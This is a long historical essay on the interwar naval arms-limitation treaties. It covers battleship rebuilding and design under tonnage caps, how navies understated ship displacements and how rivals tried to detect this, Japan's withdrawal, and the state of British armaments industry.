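Between 1933 and 1940, Italy rebuilt four battleships from before the First World War. The first two, *Conte di Cavour* and *Giulio Cesare*, got longer hulls and engines more than twice as powerful, which raised their speed from about 21 knots to about 27. The yards removed each ship's middle turret and bored out its remaining ten guns from 12 inches to 12.6. Italy had a special right to fit larger guns, but the extra speed is harder to justify under a clause that allowed rebuilding only for defence against aircraft and submarines.

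Japan rebuilt its four *Kongo*-class battlecruisers twice. In the late 1920s it added armour and bulges, which slowed them down. From 1933 it lengthened their sterns and replaced their engines, so that they could reach 30 knots and keep up with carriers. *Hiei*, which Japan had partly disarmed under the 1930 treaty, was the last to go through the second rebuild and returned to the fleet in 1940. Each ship was rated at 27,500 tons under the 1922 treaty and ended near 32,000, an increase well beyond the 3,000 tons the treaty allowed.

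Rebuilding an old battleship could give a navy much of the range, speed and deck armour of a new one. But the rebuilt *Nevada* and *Oklahoma* both sank at Pearl Harbor, and the Naval Historical Center concludes from *Nevada*'s sinking that older warships were unlikely to be watertight enough. Rebuilding also could not add ships to the fleet, so it did not change the ratio.

### Fifteen years of design under the same cap

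The treaty limit for a new battleship was 35,000 tons in both 1922 and 1937. Britain laid down *Nelson* in 1922 and *King George V* in 1937, ten months before the United States began *North Carolina*.

| | *Nelson* | *King George V* | *North Carolina* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laid down | December 1922 | January 1937 | October 1937 |
| Main guns | Nine 16-inch | Ten 14-inch | Nine 16-inch |
| Weight of one full salvo | 18,400 lb | 15,900 lb | 24,300 lb |
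| Thickest side armour | 14 inches | 15 inches | 12 inches |
| Engine power | 45,000 hp | 110,000 hp | 121,000 hp |
| Speed | 23 knots | 28 knots | 28 knots |
| Actual standard displacement | About 34,000 tons | About 36,700 tons | About 36,600 tons |

The newer ships gained most in speed. They were five knots faster because engineers had learned to get well over twice the power from machinery that was not much heavier. Neither ship was better than *Nelson* in every respect. *King George V* had slightly thicker side armour but fired a lighter salvo, because its designers kept to the 14-inch gun limit that Britain hoped other countries would adopt. According to Naval Gazing, the Admiralty did not believe that a fast ship with 16-inch guns and matching armour would fit into 35,000 tons.

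*North Carolina* does not quite disprove that belief. Its salvo weighed a third more than *Nelson*'s, mainly because the Americans had developed a much heavier shell. But they had planned the ship's armour to resist 14-inch shells and changed to 16-inch guns late in the design. Some of the improvement also came from breaking the cap, since both ships of 1937 were more than 1,500 tons over it and *Nelson* was about 1,000 tons under.

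The battlecruisers that Britain cancelled in 1922 would have displaced 48,400 tons, with nine 16-inch guns, 14-inch side armour and a speed of about 32 knots. Even after fifteen years of better engineering, no treaty battleship had all of these features. The size limit therefore held back the power of individual ships, even though the best ship a navy could build within it kept improving.

### How much of the rivalry moved

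Krepon's charge that the holiday was a fiction rests largely on the cruisers. The table tests that charge by comparing the heavy cruisers begun by 1930 with the 23 new capital ships that the three navies gave up. The capital ship tonnages are those Hughes listed in 1921, excluding the three ships that the final treaty spared.

| | United States | Britain | Japan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capital ships given up | 13 | 4 | 6 | 23 |
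| Their tonnage | 553,000 | 172,000 | 255,000 | 980,000 |
| Heavy cruisers begun, 1922–30 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 38 |
| Their tonnage | 110,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 365,200 |
| Cruisers as a share of tonnage given up | 20% | 85% | 42% | 37% |

Tonnage is a fair guide to cost, at least in British yards. *Nelson* cost about £7.5 million and a *Kent*-class cruiser about £2 million, or £200 to £220 a ton for both. At that rate the four cancelled battlecruisers would have cost nearly £40 million. Britain instead spent about £45 million on two smaller battleships and fifteen heavy cruisers. By this measure it saved nothing, but the comparison leaves out the four even more heavily armed battleships it had meant to build next and includes some new cruisers it would have needed anyway.

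The claim does not hold for the United States. It began one ton of heavy cruiser for every five tons of capital ship it gave up, and most of those cruisers came late in the decade. Congress did not simply move the money, either. Fanning writes that the House naval subcommittee cut the navy's fiscal 1923 budget by $100 million. Japan falls in between, and the table probably overstates how much Japan shifted its building, since its 1920 programme had included twelve cruisers, 32 destroyers and 28 submarines alongside the battleships.

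If the money for battleships had already run out, most of the 23 ships would never have been finished, and the treaty may have stopped only *Washington*, *Tosa* and *Kaga*. In that case, the navies gave up about 112,000 tons and began more than three times as much in cruisers. The cruisers then cannot have been a new use for battleship money, and the navies must have wanted them for other reasons.

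The new ships were also much less dangerous. The eight guns of a *Kent*-class cruiser together fired about 2,000 pounds of shell in a salvo, roughly the weight of a single shell from *Nelson*. No number of such cruisers could have given a navy what admirals of the time expected from a stronger battle line.

Quarrels shifted from battleships to other warships more completely than tonnage did. Britain and the United States were on worse terms over cruisers in 1927 than they had been over battleships in 1922, and Churchill could not see why anyone should fall out over "silly little cruisers". Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that the treaties failed to halt naval rivalry and that the system was vulnerable because it did not cover every region or every kind of weapon. His conclusion is sound for the navies' ambitions, but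 the shipbuilding is better described by a phrase from the 1920s, quoted by Fanning, that the race had slowed from "a fast gallop to a slow trot".

The London treaty of 1930 prolonged the battleship holiday and also capped the smaller ships of the three largest navies. These navies could still build larger light cruisers and rebuild old battleships, but they could no longer respond to a ban on one class by building unlimited numbers of the next largest.

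## Understated tonnage and what rivals could check

None of the three treaties provided for inspections, so all the limits relied on what each navy told the others about its own ships. Under the 1922 text from HM Stationery Office, a power had to report any warship its yards built for a country outside the treaty but not its own cruisers, a difference that lasted until 1930.

The 1930 treaty, in the text on NavWeaps, extended the reports to cruisers, and the 1936 treaty required more detail. But no treaty required a navy to declare a ship's armour, one of its heaviest parts. The magazine Shipping Wonders of the World hoped that all the important naval powers would eventually join the 1936 exchange of information, but Japan never did.

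### Counting keels

Even without inspections, rivals could see a good deal. Only a few slipways could hold a battleship, and the hull stood on one for years. *King George V* was on its slipway from January 1937 to February 1939, and the German battleship *Bismarck* from July 1936 to February 1939. Thousands of people worked in such yards, often in ports with many foreign consuls and merchant crews. Launches were usually public ceremonies.

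Rivals could also look for earlier signs. In most countries a legislature had to approve the money, and factories had to start on the guns well before the hull was ready for them. Matthew Wright explains in an article for the naval history site Navy General Board that Britain had to order the main guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936. Heavy guns and their mountings took so long to make that they limited how many ships Britain could build. Gun orders were lawful during the holiday, but a large one would have been a strong hint that a country planned to build battleships.

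The holiday was easy to check because it banned all new battleships apart from the listed exceptions. A rival only needed to know whether a ship existed, not its weight or armour. A rival that spotted a forbidden keel would also have had time to lay down its own ships in reply, since *Bismarck*, for example, took more than four years from keel-laying to commissioning.

No power is known to have secretly started a battleship during the holiday. That is only weak evidence that the risk of discovery deterred anyone, since for much of the period no government was eager to build. The years from 1934 to 1936 are a better test because Japan was already designing *Yamato* and Britain wanted new battleships. Both still waited for the holiday to end before they started building.

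### Weighing a ship from the outside

A floating ship weighs as much as the water it displaces, so anyone who knows the shape of its hull and its draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline) can calculate its weight. But the treaties limited standard displacement, which left out fuel and reserve feed water, and ships hardly ever float without them. An observer on the quay had to estimate the draught and then guess how full the tanks were.

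The Italian heavy cruiser *Gorizia* shows how large the uncertainty was. Its standard displacement was 11,712 tons, about 1,700 tons over the 10,000-ton limit, and the excess made it float roughly two feet deeper. But full tanks of fuel and water added another 2,600 tons, so a cruiser built to the limit would have floated deeper with full tanks than *Gorizia* did with its tanks nearly empty.

Britain found out about *Gorizia* by accident. In August 1936 the ship was on its way home from the Olympic sailing events at Kiel when a tank of aviation fuel exploded on board off Tangier. It reached Gibraltar on 25 August and went into a British dry dock for temporary repairs, which took until 9 September. The dry dock exposed the whole hull, so the British could measure any part of it. British officials concluded that the cruiser was over 10,000 tons but made no formal complaint.

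*Bismarck* was a harder case. According to an unsigned history on Weapons and Warfare, Germany told Britain in July 1936 that the ship would displace 35,000 tons, with a beam of 118 feet and a draught of 26 feet. The beam was correct. *Bismarck Technical Characteristics*, on the Battleship Bismarck Website, gives the true draught in standard condition as 9.33 metres, or about 30 and a half feet, and the waterline area as 5,740 square metres.

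Those figures let us test the German declaration. The declared draught of 26 feet was 1.4 metres less than the true one. Multiplying 1.4 metres by the area at the waterline gives about 8,000 cubic metres of seawater, which weighs about 8,300 metric tons. Subtracting that from the ship's real standard displacement of 43,978 metric tons leaves about 35,700, or just over 35,000 of the English tons that the treaties used. The declared draught was almost exactly right for a 35,000-ton ship with *Bismarck*'s hull. A British expert who checked the declared weight against the declared dimensions would have found them consistent. The error would have been discovered only once the ship was afloat and someone measured its draught. By then the ship had been under construction for two and a half years and was about eighteen months from joining the fleet.

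### The ships over the limit

The table lists the clearest cases of ships that exceeded a limit binding on their owners when work began. "Official" means the displacement the navy declared or published.

| Class | Laid down | Completed | Official tons | Actual standard tons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Myōkō*, heavy cruisers (Japan) | 1924–25 | 1928–29 | 10,000 | 11,633 | 16% |
| *Zara*, heavy cruisers (Italy) | 1929–31 | 1931–32 | 10,000 | 11,326–11,712 | 13–17% |
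| *Mogami*, first two light cruisers (Japan) | 1931 | 1935 | 8,500 | About 11,000 | 29% |
| *Littorio*, first two battleships (Italy) | 1934 | 1940 | 35,000 | About 40,700 | 16% |
| *Admiral Hipper*, heavy cruisers (Germany) | 1935–36 | 1939–40 | 10,000 | About 14,000 | 40% |
| *Bismarck*, battleship (Germany) | 1936 | 1940 | 35,000 | About 43,300 | 24% |

Sources differ by a few hundred tons on most of these ships, and by more on *Bismarck*. Weapons and Warfare gives its displacement as nearly 41,700 tons, but that excludes ammunition, which the treaty definition included. The exclusion probably accounts for most of the gap between the two figures.

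The limits came from different agreements. The Washington treaty forbade Japan and Italy to build an oversized ship as well as to own one. Italy therefore broke it while the *Littorio* class was still on the slipways, even though the treaty expired more than three years before the ships were finished. Germany had signed neither the Washington treaty nor the London ones, but Naval Gazing notes that it accepted their limits on individual ships in its 1935 agreement with Britain.

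Understating the weight of a cruiser could also break the limits on total tonnage. Japan's 1930 allowance of 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers was exactly the sum of four older ships at 7,100 tons each and eight newer ones at 10,000. The newer ships, four of the *Myōkō* class and four of the *Takao* class, were all well over 10,000 tons. If all eight exceeded that figure by as much as *Myōkō* did, Japan had about 13,000 uncounted tons of heavy cruisers. Its actual tonnage would then have been about 67 per cent of the American allowance rather than 60, close to the 70 per cent that its admirals had demanded and the Americans had refused.

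### Fraud, growth and a footnote

A ship can come out overweight by mistake, because designers estimate the weight of thousands of parts before anyone makes them and navies add equipment during construction. British and American ships show roughly how large such errors were, since those two countries were the least suspected of cheating. Britain's *Nelson* came out about 3 per cent under its limit, and *Pensacola*, the first American heavy cruiser, about 9 per cent under. *King George V* and *North Carolina* came out about 5 per cent over the 35,000 tons their designers had planned for, although the signatories had raised the limit to 45,000 by the time either ship entered service.

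Honest errors fell on both sides of the limit, but every ship in the table was at least 13 per cent above its official weight. That is too consistent to be bad luck, though some of the excesses were more deliberate than others.

By most accounts, the *Myōkō* class began as a genuine attempt at a 10,000-ton cruiser. The naval staff then insisted on adding torpedo tubes that the designer had left out, and the finished ships were heavier than calculated. The Washington treaty did not require Japan to report on its cruisers. The deception came in 1930, when Japan let treaty negotiators count each ship as 10,000 tons.

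*Mogami* is a plainer case. The 1930 treaty required Japan to declare the ship's displacement, and Japan gave 8,500 tons, even though the ship had engines of 152,000 horsepower. The American *Brooklyn* type, with as many guns and much less powerful engines, needed nearly 10,000 tons. The Japanese designers saved some weight by making the hull too light, but no plausible saving could have brought such a ship down to 8,500 tons. After a typhoon damaged *Mogami* in 1935, the navy had to strengthen the ship, which made it heavier still. Its later change of guns was lawful.

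The Italian navy's first heavy cruisers had high speed and light armour. Some of its leaders then wanted better protection, and the *Zara* class had side armour up to 150 millimetres thick, compared with 102 on *Myōkō*. The Italians gave up some speed for this, but not enough to stay under 10,000 tons. In Germany the decision seems to have come from the head of the navy, Admiral Erich Raeder, who, according to Weapons and Warfare, told his designers to plan for a real displacement of 45,000 tons.

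The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* are a different case because the United States stated its reasoning openly. As the previous section described, it claimed an extra 3,000 tons for each ship in a footnote, under the clause on rebuilding old ships.

The wording gives this reading some support, but on balance the objection looks stronger. The clause covers carriers as well as capital ships, and it allows the powers to add protection to "existing tonnage", which the two unfinished hulls arguably were. But the clause deals with changes to ships that a power had retained, and both hulls were on the American scrapping list. The United States could keep them only under the article on carriers, which limited each to 33,000 tons. A hull still under construction is also not an old ship in need of better protection.

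The reading also left the navy 69,000 tons for other carriers instead of 63,000, because the two ships counted as 66,000 tons rather than 72,000. Still, any government that read the footnote knew what the Americans had done and could argue about it or do the same, while nobody outside Italy knew what the Italians had done with *Zara*.

### What the intelligence services worked out

The German figures for *Bismarck* described a broad ship with a shallow draught, which would suit the Baltic. The Director of Naval Construction, the Admiralty's chief ship designer, reasonably but wrongly concluded that Germany meant to use it mainly against the Soviet Union, and some senior officers agreed. By early 1937 others in the Naval Intelligence Division were arguing, correctly, that the Germans were probably lying, and that the ship was larger, deeper and better suited to raiding in the open ocean.

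Captain Thomas Troubridge, the British naval attaché in Berlin, doubted German intentions more generally. In December 1936 he wrote that Germany would one day break the Anglo-German agreement as it had its other agreements, "but the time is not yet". His warning reached naval intelligence and the commander of the Home Fleet but not the Foreign Office. Weapons and Warfare suggests that the ambassador wanted Troubridge to stick to naval matters. After the war Troubridge said he had been wary but had hoped the Germans would observe the limits. He recalled that a British diplomat in Hamburg had noticed after the launch that *Bismarck* sat deeper in the water than it should have.

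*'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (Maiolo, 1996) is about the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy in these years. Some officers doubted the German figures, but their suspicion never became a settled view, and Britain learned *Bismarck*'s full displacement only after the war.

American intelligence on Japan had a similar weakness. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, a University of Calgary thesis, finds that American assessments of Japanese industry and strategy between the wars were highly accurate, while those of tactics and technology were flawed. It argues that the accurate assessments mattered more because the United States planned to win a long war of attrition. For that purpose, knowing how many ships Japanese yards could build was more useful than knowing the weight of any one ship.

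### The secrecy around *Yamato*

Japan hid *Yamato* more thoroughly than any navy had hidden a battleship before. The navy built it in a dock at Kure behind screens and under a partial roof. The slipway for its sister ship *Musashi*, at Nagasaki, was in view of the American and British consulates, so the builders hung huge curtains of sisal rope and put up a warehouse to block the line of sight. The government disguised part of the cost in the budget as three destroyers and a submarine that it never meant to build. Both ships carried 18.1-inch guns, which the navy officially called 16-inch.

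None of this broke a treaty. Japan laid *Yamato*'s keel in November 1937, ten months after the older treaties expired, and it had not signed the treaty of 1936. When the United States, Britain and France asked in February 1938 whether Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, Japan had no obligation to answer and declined to tell them.

Japan's concealment of its new battleships was the most determined of the period, and no foreigner could enter the yards where they were built. Foreign governments still knew about the ships and assumed that they were large. According to Wright, Japanese diplomats hinted at 40,000 tons, and both the Americans and the British expected at least 43,000. *Yamato*'s standard displacement was about 63,000 tons, so rivals had underestimated it by about a third. (Wright's figure of more than 69,000 is probably for a ship with much of its fuel aboard,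 and Hoffman's 72,000 is for one with full tanks.)

### Why governments kept quiet

Suspicions about tonnage seldom turned into accusations. According to Wright, accusing a government of cheating meant accusing it of breaking international law, with consequences far beyond naval affairs. Nobody could do that without solid evidence, which was not available. Governments therefore preferred to protect themselves with escalator clauses.

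This fits *Bismarck*, about which the British had only inferences, but not *Gorizia*, which they had in their own dock. They probably saw nothing to gain by protesting about *Gorizia*. The Washington treaty had only four months left and provided no court to hear a complaint and no penalty for a breach. Britain also hoped Italy would sign the new treaty of 1936 and had an interest in keeping Mussolini from moving closer to Hitler. A public quarrel over 1,700 tons would have made both less likely.

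Britain had both financial and political reasons not to question Germany's tonnage figures. If ministers had accepted that *Bismarck* was a much larger ship, they would have had to explain why Britain was building smaller ones, and perhaps pay for bigger ones. According to Weapons and Warfare, political leaders did not want to look too closely while they were trying to appease Hitler. That may be too harsh on the Admiralty, whose designer had made an honest technical mistake, and it leaves out what Britain gained from its naval agreement with Germany. Maiolo (2014), in *Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?*, stresses how hard the Admiralty worked to hamper the rise of other naval powers. Holding Germany to 35 per cent of British strength served that aim even if some German ships were too heavy, and an open accusation would have put the agreement at risk.

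The 1936 treaty, as reproduced on NavWeaps, required governments to keep the information they received confidential until the country that supplied it chose to publish it. Until then, independent naval experts could not compare the declarations and point out implausible ones.

### How much the extra tons mattered

Naval Gazing makes the best case that the cheating did little harm. It accepts that Japan, Italy and Germany cheated extensively, but argues that the limits still determined how far they could go. A "10,000-ton" cruiser that actually displaced 12,000 tons gave a rival a substantial advantage, but it was far less dangerous than the 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns that a navy could have built without a limit. A navy that wanted others to believe its official figure had to keep the ship's appearance roughly consistent with it.

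The war offers some support for this view, and for Hoffman's finding that the extra weight of Japanese cruisers did not change any battle. British forces sank three of the four *Zara*-class cruisers in one night off Cape Matapan in March 1941. An aircraft had already disabled *Pola* with a torpedo, and the thicker armour of *Zara* and *Fiume* did not save them from the 15-inch guns of British battleships. Two *Myōkō*-class ships won an important victory in the Java Sea in February 1942, mainly with torpedoes. But Britain's heavy cruisers also carried torpedo tubes and stayed close to 10,000 tons, so Japan could have armed its cruisers with torpedoes without breaking the limit.

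*Bismarck* is the strongest evidence on the other side. Weapons and Warfare complains that Britain's new battleships kept to the treaties and were individually inferior. *King George V* was a knot slower than *Bismarck*, had smaller guns and, by this account, was less well protected overall. In May 1941 *Bismarck* sank *Hood* and drove off *Prince of Wales*, a sister ship of *King George V*. *Prince of Wales* had been in service for only a few months and had trouble with its turrets. Three days later *King George V* and *Rodney*, one of the two battleships that Britain had built under the Washington treaty, caught *Bismarck* after an aircraft's torpedo had jammed its rudder, and wrecked it with gunfire.

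Honest German figures would have helped Britain less than this complaint implies. The declaration came in July 1936, and the British had to order the guns for their next five battleships by the end of that year. They also could not have copied *Bismarck*, which had a beam of 118 feet. Wright records a warning from Admiral Ernle Chatfield, the head of the navy, that British home yards could not dock a ship with a beam of more than 110 feet. With more notice, Britain might have built battleships of about 40,000 tons with heavier guns, but they would have entered service later. Britain would then have had fewer modern battleships in 1941, when Germany had at most two of the *Bismarck* class and the number of ships mattered more than the quality of any one ship.

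## How the limits ended and who was ready to build

Japan could lawfully build *Yamato* because it had withdrawn from the treaties under their own terms. Its withdrawal ended the building holiday and the limits on fleet totals for all five powers. How well each navy fared afterwards depended partly on how it had used the advance notice of Japan's withdrawal, and partly on whether its country still had factories that could make heavy guns and armour.

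### The split in the Japanese navy

Admiral Katō Tomosaburō had accepted the 60 per cent ratio because it held the Americans well below what they could afford to build. Katō Kanji, a naval adviser at the same conference and no relation, saw the treaties as a way for Britain and the United States to protect their interests in China and stop Japan's empire from growing. Maiolo (2016), in *Arms Races in International Politics*, thinks both men were partly right. Japan gained security and status from the ratio, but the international order of the 1920s rested partly on joint British and American control of the sea.

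Two factions formed around these views. The treaty faction was strongest in the navy ministry, while the fleet faction looked to Katō Kanji for leadership. In 1930 the treaty faction and the cabinet pushed through the first London treaty, but that was the last time they could overrule their opponents. The same government had tied the yen to gold in January 1930, just as world trade was collapsing. In a 2022 lecture, *What was the Relationship between Military Power and International Order*, Maiolo argues that this timing was disastrous and helped lead to war in Manchuria.

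Japanese troops began conquering Manchuria in September 1931. In May 1932 young navy men murdered the prime minister during a failed coup, and power moved from party politicians to officers and senior officials. Between 1933 and 1935 the fleet faction took the top posts in the navy ministry and on the naval staff. It made the cabinet more than double spending on new warships and demand equality with the American navy.

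Officials in Washington and London expected Japan to give way once its leaders saw they could not outbuild both countries together. A similar fear had helped persuade Katō Tomosaburō to accept limits in 1921, but it did not sway the men who now ran the navy. On 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty.

### The London talks

When the powers met in London in December 1935, Japan proposed a "common upper limit", a single tonnage ceiling for the largest navies. Each navy could divide its tonnage among whatever ships it liked. French admirals had promoted the same idea in earlier disarmament talks.

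That May, Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, told a Senate committee that the proposal meant changing the ratio from 5-5-3 to either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5 (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). He accepted that Japan had a right to equal security but thought the treaties already provided it. He said equal fleets would make Japan the stronger power because the powers had different needs and were not equally vulnerable.

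This argument suited Britain, which had to guard an empire in several oceans, better than it suited the United States. The Americans already kept most of their battle fleet on the Pacific coast and could send it against Japan as one force. But they would have had to fight thousands of miles from their main bases, so Davis's conclusion probably holds for a war in Japanese waters.

Japan walked out in January 1936, but it was not alone in disliking the ratios. Davis told the senators that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to renew them. His account overstated British support. According to Maiolo, the Foreign Office and the Admiralty had concluded that nothing hurt national pride or stirred up rivalry as much as a published ranking of navies. They wanted a treaty that limited types of ship and disclosed building plans in advance, and they expected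 fleets to settle into what they saw as the natural order, with the Royal Navy first.

The US Navy's General Board wanted to keep the ratios. It suspected that Britain meant to overtake the US Navy, and it had found that the argument for building "up to treaty strength" worked in Congress. The American negotiators gave up the ratios only when Japan's position had made them impossible. The limits on fleet totals might therefore have been at risk in 1936 even if Japan had been willing to stay at 60 per cent.

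Britain and the United States also disagreed about size. The Admiralty wanted to limit battleships to 25,000 tons, because smaller ships were cheaper to build and maintain. The Americans would not go below 35,000, since their ships might have to fight after crossing 7,000 miles of ocean. The treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in March kept the limit at 35,000 tons. Italy agreed with its terms but would not sign while it was under League of Nations sanctions for invading Ethiopia.

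Davis recommended the treaty to the Senate, saying it "may be more enduring" than its predecessors because it was less rigid. Its limit on battleship guns failed within about a year of his speech, and its original limit on battleship tonnage failed within little more than two years.

### Bigger guns, then bigger ships

The limits on guns and tonnage rose at different times and under different clauses. Japan did not accept the 14-inch gun limit by the deadline of 1 April 1937, so the limit automatically returned to 16 inches.

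Britain had hoped to use that change. In January 1936 it approved a schedule of ten new battleships over five annual programmes, with two ships in the first and three in the second. The first two, *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*, were to have 14-inch guns, but the Admiralty hoped for 16-inch guns on the next three. Matthew Wright explains in Navy General Board that the timetable made this impossible, because the Admiralty had to order the guns by late 1936 and Japanese diplomats would not reveal before the deadline what their government meant to do. Britain therefore ordered 14-inch guns for all five ships.

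The Americans did not lay down *North Carolina* until October 1937, so they could wait for the answer and change the design. Britain had pressed for the smaller gun mainly to save money, and it became the only signatory to build battleships around it. It could have avoided this by delaying three ships, but it wanted new battleships quickly and could not know how long the uncertainty would last. If the deadline had been six months earlier, Britain would not have had to choose between delaying the ships and accepting the smaller gun.

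The tonnage limit did not rise automatically and stayed at 35,000 tons after April 1937. For about a year, British and American designers tried to fit 16-inch guns and matching armour into that weight. The Americans produced the *South Dakota* class of 1939, which reused the name of the ships scrapped in 1923. To raise the limit, the signatories had to invoke the escalator clause, which covered oversized ships built by countries outside the treaty.

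The signatories had no proof that Japan's ships were over the limit, but they decided that its refusal to describe them was reason enough to act. They opened talks on 31 March 1938. On 30 June, at the end of the treaty's three-month consultation period, they signed a protocol raising the limit to 45,000 tons.

The new figure came from the United States. The British wanted about 40,000 tons, because anything much larger would need new docks they could not easily afford. Stanley Goodall, the Admiralty's chief ship designer, thought Britain could accept 43,000 if pressed. After losing the argument, Britain announced that it would still build nothing over 40,000 tons and hoped the rest of Europe would follow. Maiolo calls this hope unrealistic, since Germany and the Soviet Union were already building or planning larger ships.

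The escalator clause let the countries that stayed in the treaty respond to one that had left, while keeping their other obligations to each other. But it was slow in practice. Japan laid *Yamato*'s keel in November 1937, and the United States began its first 45,000-ton battleship, *Iowa*, 31 months later, in June 1940. The consultation took only three of those months. Designing the ship, finding the money and preparing a yard took most of the rest.

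The remaining limits soon ended too. In December 1938 Germany told Britain that it would build as many submarines as the British had, and in April 1939 Hitler renounced the naval agreement altogether. Britain abandoned the treaty limits when war began that September.

### What two years' notice was worth

The Washington replacement tables allowed three years to build a battleship, and most of the new ships took longer. *King George V* took about three years and nine months from keel-laying to commissioning, and *Yamato* took just over four years. A country that received notice at the end of 1934 could not have built a battleship in response by the end of 1936, even if the treaty had allowed it to start at once.

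But Japan, which had given notice, also had to wait. It could not lawfully lay down a battleship before 1937, and a ship begun then would not join the fleet until about 1940. Together, the notice period and the building time gave other countries at least five years' warning of the first new Japanese battleship. The actual interval was seven years, as *Yamato* entered service on 16 December 1941, nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

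The two-year notice period weakens the R Street Institute's complaint that a country could leave openly and gain a lead while its former partners were still adjusting. Japan used the period to prepare. Its planners had first imagined a battleship with 20-inch guns, and by the summer of 1936 its naval architects had settled on a more balanced design with 18-inch guns. But the other powers could also design ships in those two years, and they could enlarge their gun and armour factories, which no treaty limited.

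Britain was slow to prepare. *Planning and Profits* (Miller, 2015), a University of Glasgow thesis on British naval arms firms, traces the government's preparations through the papers of its supply committees and the firms. The government announced large-scale rearmament in a White Paper in March 1936, fourteen months after Japan's notice. That summer the Admiralty asked Beardmore, one of only three British makers of armour plate, to double its capacity. Work on the enlargement began in October, less than three months before the holiday ended.

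### One maker of turrets

The government had known about the problem for years. In March 1933 a committee of supply officers reported on twelve companies that had been important arms makers in 1914. Only Vickers, which had absorbed its rival Armstrong Whitworth, could still take large orders of every kind. Three of the companies had closed, and a fourth had given up arms work. Beardmore took small orders for naval guns, John Brown no longer made gun forgings, and Cammell Laird had lost most of its capacity. The other three had few orders or none.

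This list is weaker evidence against the naval treaties than it looks, because Birmingham Small Arms and London Small Arms had made rifles and several of the other firms mainly made shells. These firms would have lost most of their work after 1918 even if battleship building had continued. A second report from the same month describes the naval trade better.

| What a large warship needed | British makers listed in 1933 |
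|---|---|
| Engines | 13 |
| Hull | 11 |
| Armour plate | 3 |
| Guns | 2 |
| Gun turrets | 1 |

Most of these hull builders could not have built a battleship. The five yards that could each laid down one of the *King George V* class in 1937. Britain still had enough slipways but only one supplier of turrets, Vickers-Armstrongs. Guns and turrets could make up about 40 per cent of a warship's cost, and making them required skills that few workers had.

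The shortage of guns and mountings was obvious once the holiday ended. In March 1937 Lord Weir, a Scottish industrialist who advised the government on arms production, calculated that the navy would need at least 450 of them by 1940. The navy had to divide them between new ships and old ones that needed new weapons. In October Reginald Henderson, the admiral in charge of shipbuilding, warned that the navy could not fully arm its planned ships over the next three years "however many slipways were available". The *King George V* contract ran almost six months late. When war began, the navy's newest battleships were still *Nelson* and *Rodney*, begun in 1922.

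The lost years also cost Britain money. In 1926 warship builders formed a secret cartel, the Warshipbuilders' Committee, which shared out orders and fixed prices. Miller thinks it kept yards open that would otherwise have closed, at no direct cost to the government. But when orders returned, the firms doubled their profit margins on Admiralty work to more than 30 per cent.

### The treaties, the slump and the Cabinet

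Maiolo estimates that British warship and merchant shipbuilding capacity, including large slipways, skilled labour and armour works, shrank by half between 1929 and 1935. He attributes this to fewer cruiser orders, the five extra years of the battleship holiday, and the collapse of merchant shipbuilding in the Depression. The 1930 treaty extended the holiday and was partly responsible for the drop in cruiser orders.

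During the 1920s the Admiralty used orders and subsidies to keep enough industry alive to begin replacing battleships in 1931, as the original treaty allowed. The new treaty extended the holiday and postponed that work just as the yards lost their merchant customers. Heavy turrets had no civilian buyers, so the holiday probably contributed more to the decline in turret making than to the loss of ordinary shipyards. It is hard to say how much would have survived without the extension, because a government trying to cut spending in 1931 might have postponed the battleships anyway.

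The American experience suggests that the holiday alone need not have ruined the industry. American shipbuilders were under the same ban but had nearly full order books for civilian ships until 1934. Roosevelt's job-creation money and that year's naval act then gave them cruisers, destroyers and other smaller warships to build until battleship work resumed in 1937. French, Italian and Japanese yards survived on state orders and subsidies.

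British ministers could have paid to keep gun and armour works open without breaking any treaty. In 1932 and 1933, their supply committees raised the shortages of guns, mountings and armour. Miller blames the later delays mostly on the Cabinet, which listened to such advice but did little about it. Even in February 1937, the Cabinet agreed to start some warships later than the navy wanted, to avoid disrupting merchant shipbuilding.

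Private firms had little reason to risk their own money on spare capacity for making battleship armour, so a government that wanted it had to pay for it. James Lithgow, who took control of Beardmore in early 1936, thought the plant it needed would have little commercial value by 1940. He turned down an interest-free loan and made the Treasury pay the whole cost. His caution was reasonable after the long holiday and a change of policy every few years.

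Compliance was therefore partly to blame for leaving Britain unready. The longer holiday helped to destroy capacity that Britain later needed, but it did not prevent the government from preserving or rebuilding it, and ministers had at least three years to start. The British evidence does little to support Samuel Eliot Morison's broader claim that the United States would have been better prepared if it had never signed, because American yards kept working and Congress had not paid for all the ships that the treaties allowed.

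### Unready compared with whom?

Maiolo calls the decline of British naval power between the wars a "persistent myth". Even after the cuts, Britain had the largest shipbuilding industry in the world. In 1936 and 1937 it laid down five battleships, more than any other country, along with four aircraft carriers and fourteen cruisers.

Maiolo and Miller disagree less than this might suggest, because Miller compares British industry with what the government needed from it, while Maiolo compares it with the industries of Britain's rivals. Maiolo himself thinks Britain was vulnerable from 1936 to 1941. It had enough capacity to replace its old ships but not to expand the fleet, so it could not have matched Japan, the United States, Germany, Italy, France and the Soviet Union if they had all begun building at top speed.

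The Admiralty wanted the 1936 treaty for this reason. Maiolo compares Britain to a runner who has to persuade the other runners to slow down for a while. The strategist Colin Gray had argued that arms control is possible only when it is unnecessary, and that it is otherwise dangerous because it weakens the countries that want to keep the peace. Maiolo replies that a leading power can use arms control to prolong its lead. The treaty prolonged Britain's lead only briefly, but Gray's argument doesn't account for a country that uses the time gained from an agreement to build.

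Britain's rivals also had far larger plans than they could carry out. In January 1939 Hitler gave top priority to Germany's Z-Plan, which called for six battleships of 60,000 tons and more than 200 submarines over ten years, but the war began eight months later. Italian planners wanted a fleet two thirds the size of the Royal Navy, but calculated that at their current pace they would finish it in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union wanted twenty battleships but lacked the engineers to build them, so it used talks on joining the treaty system to seek British technology.

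In his lecture, Maiolo argues that Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States all rearmed early enough and on a sufficient scale, although this failed to prevent war. That is hard to accept for the Royal Navy. Britain had done more than its rivals to prepare, but not enough for a war in 1939. The Admiralty's plans assumed peace in Europe until at least the mid-1940s, and its first new battleship was more than a year from completion when the war started.

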